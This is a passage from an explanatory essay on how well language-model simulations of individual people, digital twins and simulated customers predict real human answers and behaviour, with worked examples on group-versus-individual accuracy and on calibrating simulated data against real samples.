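The correction is reasonable, since a simulation can't be expected to predict answers that the person would change within two weeks, but it makes a high score easier to get than it looks. A revised version of the study, run with Claude Opus 5.5, reports that always choosing the most common answer to each question would be right 59.3 per cent of the time. The participants' own consistency in that version was 79.5 per cent, so this rule gets a scaled score of 0.75 without using any information about the individual.

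A stricter scale would put the most common answer at 0 and people's own consistency at 1. With only demographic facts, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 60.4 per cent of the time, which is 0.05 on this scale. With the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions, it was right 72.8 per cent of the time:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

This good result counts against Sutton's statement. The interviews contained the answer to only about one question in ten, though they gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Sutton could fairly reply that the useful part was the two-hour interview with a real person, because without it the model did little better than guessing the most common answer.

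The extra information did not help with five economic games, in which participants made choices such as how to share real money with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error of the simulated choices was 0.27 to 0.29, whatever information the model had about the person. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices changed by 0.21 over two weeks. The simulated players came closer than real ones to the choice that earns the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

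### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person, though engineers also use the term for a simulated copy of a place. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. In 19 new studies, the team asked the participants and their twins the same questions, measuring 164 outcomes such as how willing people were to share an article or apply for a job.

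The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.20. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with error as a share of the answer scale. By this measure, the long questionnaire added almost nothing to accuracy. The twins scored 0.748, while the same model scored 0.746 with only demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

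Even the twins' averages were not very accurate. They differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The average of a random sample of n people is typically off by 1/√n standard deviations, so eight real people would have done about as well as the whole set of twins. Peng and colleagues round this to ten people. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation in any version was 0.23.

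Park's revised results are better than Peng's partly because the task was easier. The General Social Survey asks about settled opinions and circumstances, which people talk about in interviews, while many of Peng's studies used new material. A better model and richer information may also have helped. Park and colleagues checked for one of the faults Peng had found, that twins' answers tended to be closer to the model's generic answers than to the person's. With demographic facts alone, the simulations agreed with the generic answers 75 per cent of the time and with the person 61 per cent. With interviews and survey answers, they agreed with the generic answers 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent.

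Predicting what an individual will do on social media has proved about as hard as Peng's tasks. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, published in September 2026, tested 27 models on 1,511 Serbian adults who had said how they would react to 56 invented posts. According to Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, the models matched 70.7 per cent of the reactions, while always predicting the most common reaction would have matched 79.3 per cent. In a second test, the models predicted only whether the person would like or dislike a post, and the best models reached 0.29 on a form of correlation that gives no credit for guessing the common answer.

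### Why a model can be right about the group and wrong about its members

Suppose four people rate a policy from 0 to 10, and hearing an argument for it would raise each rating by one point. A model simulates all four, with and without the argument:

| Person | Real rating | Simulated rating | Real rating after the argument | Simulated rating after the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
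| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The simulation exactly matches the two averages and the effect of the argument. But the correlation between the real and simulated ratings is only 0.18, and the simulated ratings vary only slightly more than half as much as the real ones. The typical error is 2 points, the same as predicting 5 for everyone. In the simulation, A, the policy's strongest opponent, is one of its two strongest supporters.

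The individual errors cancel in the average because some predictions are too high and others too low. Hewitt's correlation of 0.85 is across hundreds of effects, while Peng's 0.20 is across people. A model can predict which effects will be larger if it has learned which arguments Americans tend to find persuasive, even if it cannot tell how one American differs from another.

Sutton's statement is therefore too strong for groups, at least when the questions are familiar. It is more accurate in his own example, since he wanted to know what particular investors were thinking that day.

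### Simulated users of AI agents

AI companies also use language models to imitate the people who will use their products. In τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, the agent has to change a flight or return an order while a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

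The simulated customers were too easy to serve because they were more polite and cooperative than people and tended to give all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas a person might have complained. They also rated the service too highly, by 18 per cent of the rating scale for GPT-5.1. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, ratings and task results into a likeness score out of 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

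Some simulators did much better at predicting how often the agent would succeed. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates at each level. The rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by about 10 percentage points on average, only slightly more than the 8-point difference between one group of people and another. With the newer GPT-5.1, the difference was 17 points. A company that only needs a rough success rate may get a usable estimate from the right simulator, but it can't assume that a more capable model will give a better estimate.

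Customers also differ from each other. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. The researchers had chosen the tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers was spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, averaging 50. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45 per cent of the time, fairly close to the simulated average.

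The figures for particular tasks and people were much less accurate. On the tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts with simulated customers, it succeeded with Americans 31 per cent of the time. Some of that difference is probably luck, since an agent that succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time has a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row. That kind of luck can't explain the difference between groups of participants. The agent succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39 per cent by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52 and 33 per cent. A company that tested its agent only on the usual simulated customer would have missed these differences.

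The excessive politeness may come partly from the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study that compared raw and assistant versions of three families of open models on records of experiments with about 208,000 participants. The raw versions predicted people's answers better in nearly every comparison, and the gap grew with each new generation of models.

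### Familiar questions and new situations

A model may predict a published experiment correctly because it trained on the paper that reported the result. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the results of 276 field experiments, which test how people behave in ordinary life rather than how they answer surveys. The predictions were 78 per cent accurate, but all the experiments had been published, so that figure may partly reflect the training data. The predictions were less accurate for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

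Peng and colleagues found signs of such leakage in their twins. People tend to stay with an option already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one, so they had apparently reproduced the published finding without having the tendency behind it.

Leakage doesn't explain all the good results, however. Hewitt's unpublished experiments rule it out, and so does a test in TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*. In that test, GPT-4 predicted the answers to new questionnaires before anyone had filled them in. Its predictions for the group correlated at 0.71 and 0.85 with the answers 600 people later gave.

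But an unpublished experiment can still be familiar. A new message about vaccination resembles many that researchers have already tested, much as Dubai's record rain resembled storms elsewhere in the weather models' training data. Predictions get worse when the result depends on more than a single message. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, an argument might persuade young people but annoy their parents.

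In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) tested models that predict behaviour from a written description of an experiment. Under new experimental conditions, some predictions were badly wrong or reversed the true relationship, and the standard checks had not revealed the problem beforehand. The models had relied on accidental patterns in the descriptions. Google's flu program nearly made the same mistake with basketball searches.

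Simulations in which artificial people respond to each other can be even less stable, because each reply affects the next. Ferrara (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Minor changes to the format of the players' descriptions and the wording of the instructions shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in one model, while the same change shifted it by only 1 point in another. A researcher would need results from real players to choose between the versions.

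In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained language models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which made the models' predictions more accurate in studies they had not trained on. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a language-model simulation with a conventional statistical model that predicts answers from demographic facts. On questions the simulation had not seen, it put about 4.5 per cent of the answers in the wrong category, against 5.1 per cent for the statistical model. The gain is modest, and the questions came from families of surveys that were part of the simulation's training data.

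Opinions that have just changed are harder to predict, because even a model given this week's news has to infer how people reacted to it. Bickley warns that simulated respondents may be least reliable for emerging issues and fast-moving events, which is often when people most want a poll.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, sees nothing wrong with using a model to forecast an election, because forecasters don't have to talk to voters and the vote count will show who was right. But a poll of what people think today is a measurement with no later count to check it against, so if a simulation replaces the poll, nobody will find out when the simulation is wrong.

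### Correcting simulated answers with a sample of real ones

Simulated answers are cheap and real ones are accurate, so researchers have looked for ways to use both. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, compare several methods and provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between them. In the simplest method, the model simulates everyone in a large group, and the researchers also question a random sample of the same people:

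estimate = simulated average for the group + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the sample

The second term corrects the model's bias. For example, if the simulated ratings are all 2 points too high, the average difference in the sample will be close to −2. But the correction has its own random error, which depends on how well the model predicts individuals.

The four people who rated the policy show how this can go wrong. Their real ratings have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 5. The differences between their real and simulated ratings are −4, 1, 1 and 2, which have a variance of 5.5. If the researchers sampled from a large group of such people, the combined estimate would have 10 per cent more variance than one based on the real answers alone. They would do better to ignore the simulation, even though it gets the average exactly right.

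The remedy is to calibrate the simulated answers by multiplying them by a fixed number in both parts of the formula. In the example the best number is one third, and it reduces the variance to 4.83. In general, if ρ (rho) is the correlation between real and simulated answers, the best that calibration can do is

variance with the simulation / variance without it = 1 − ρ²

With the correlation of 0.18 in the example, the study therefore needs only about 3 per cent fewer real participants. To halve the number, the correlation would have to be about 0.71, far above the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found.

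*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) tried this with GPT-5.4 on two of the experiments Peng's team had run, each with 600 participants. The experiments tested whether people were more likely to agree to organ donation or green energy when they had to opt out rather than opt in. The twins' own estimates of the effects were badly biased. Combining them with the real answers without calibration increased the variance by 36 per cent for organ donation and 8 per cent for green energy.

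*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) calculates the most that calibration could reduce the number of human participants needed, across a range of experiments with the same group of people. In most of the experiments, the twins contained very little information about individuals, even where the average effects looked plausible. A correlation below 0.10 reduces the variance by less than 1 per cent. In the best case the reduction was 6.7 per cent, so 933 real participants and their twins could give estimates as precise as those from 1,000 participants alone.

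Making the twins also takes time and money. Peng's participants spent an average of 145 minutes on the questionnaires, and Park and colleagues paid each of theirs $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. Park and colleagues therefore recommend such detailed simulations mainly when researchers expect to use them for many purposes.
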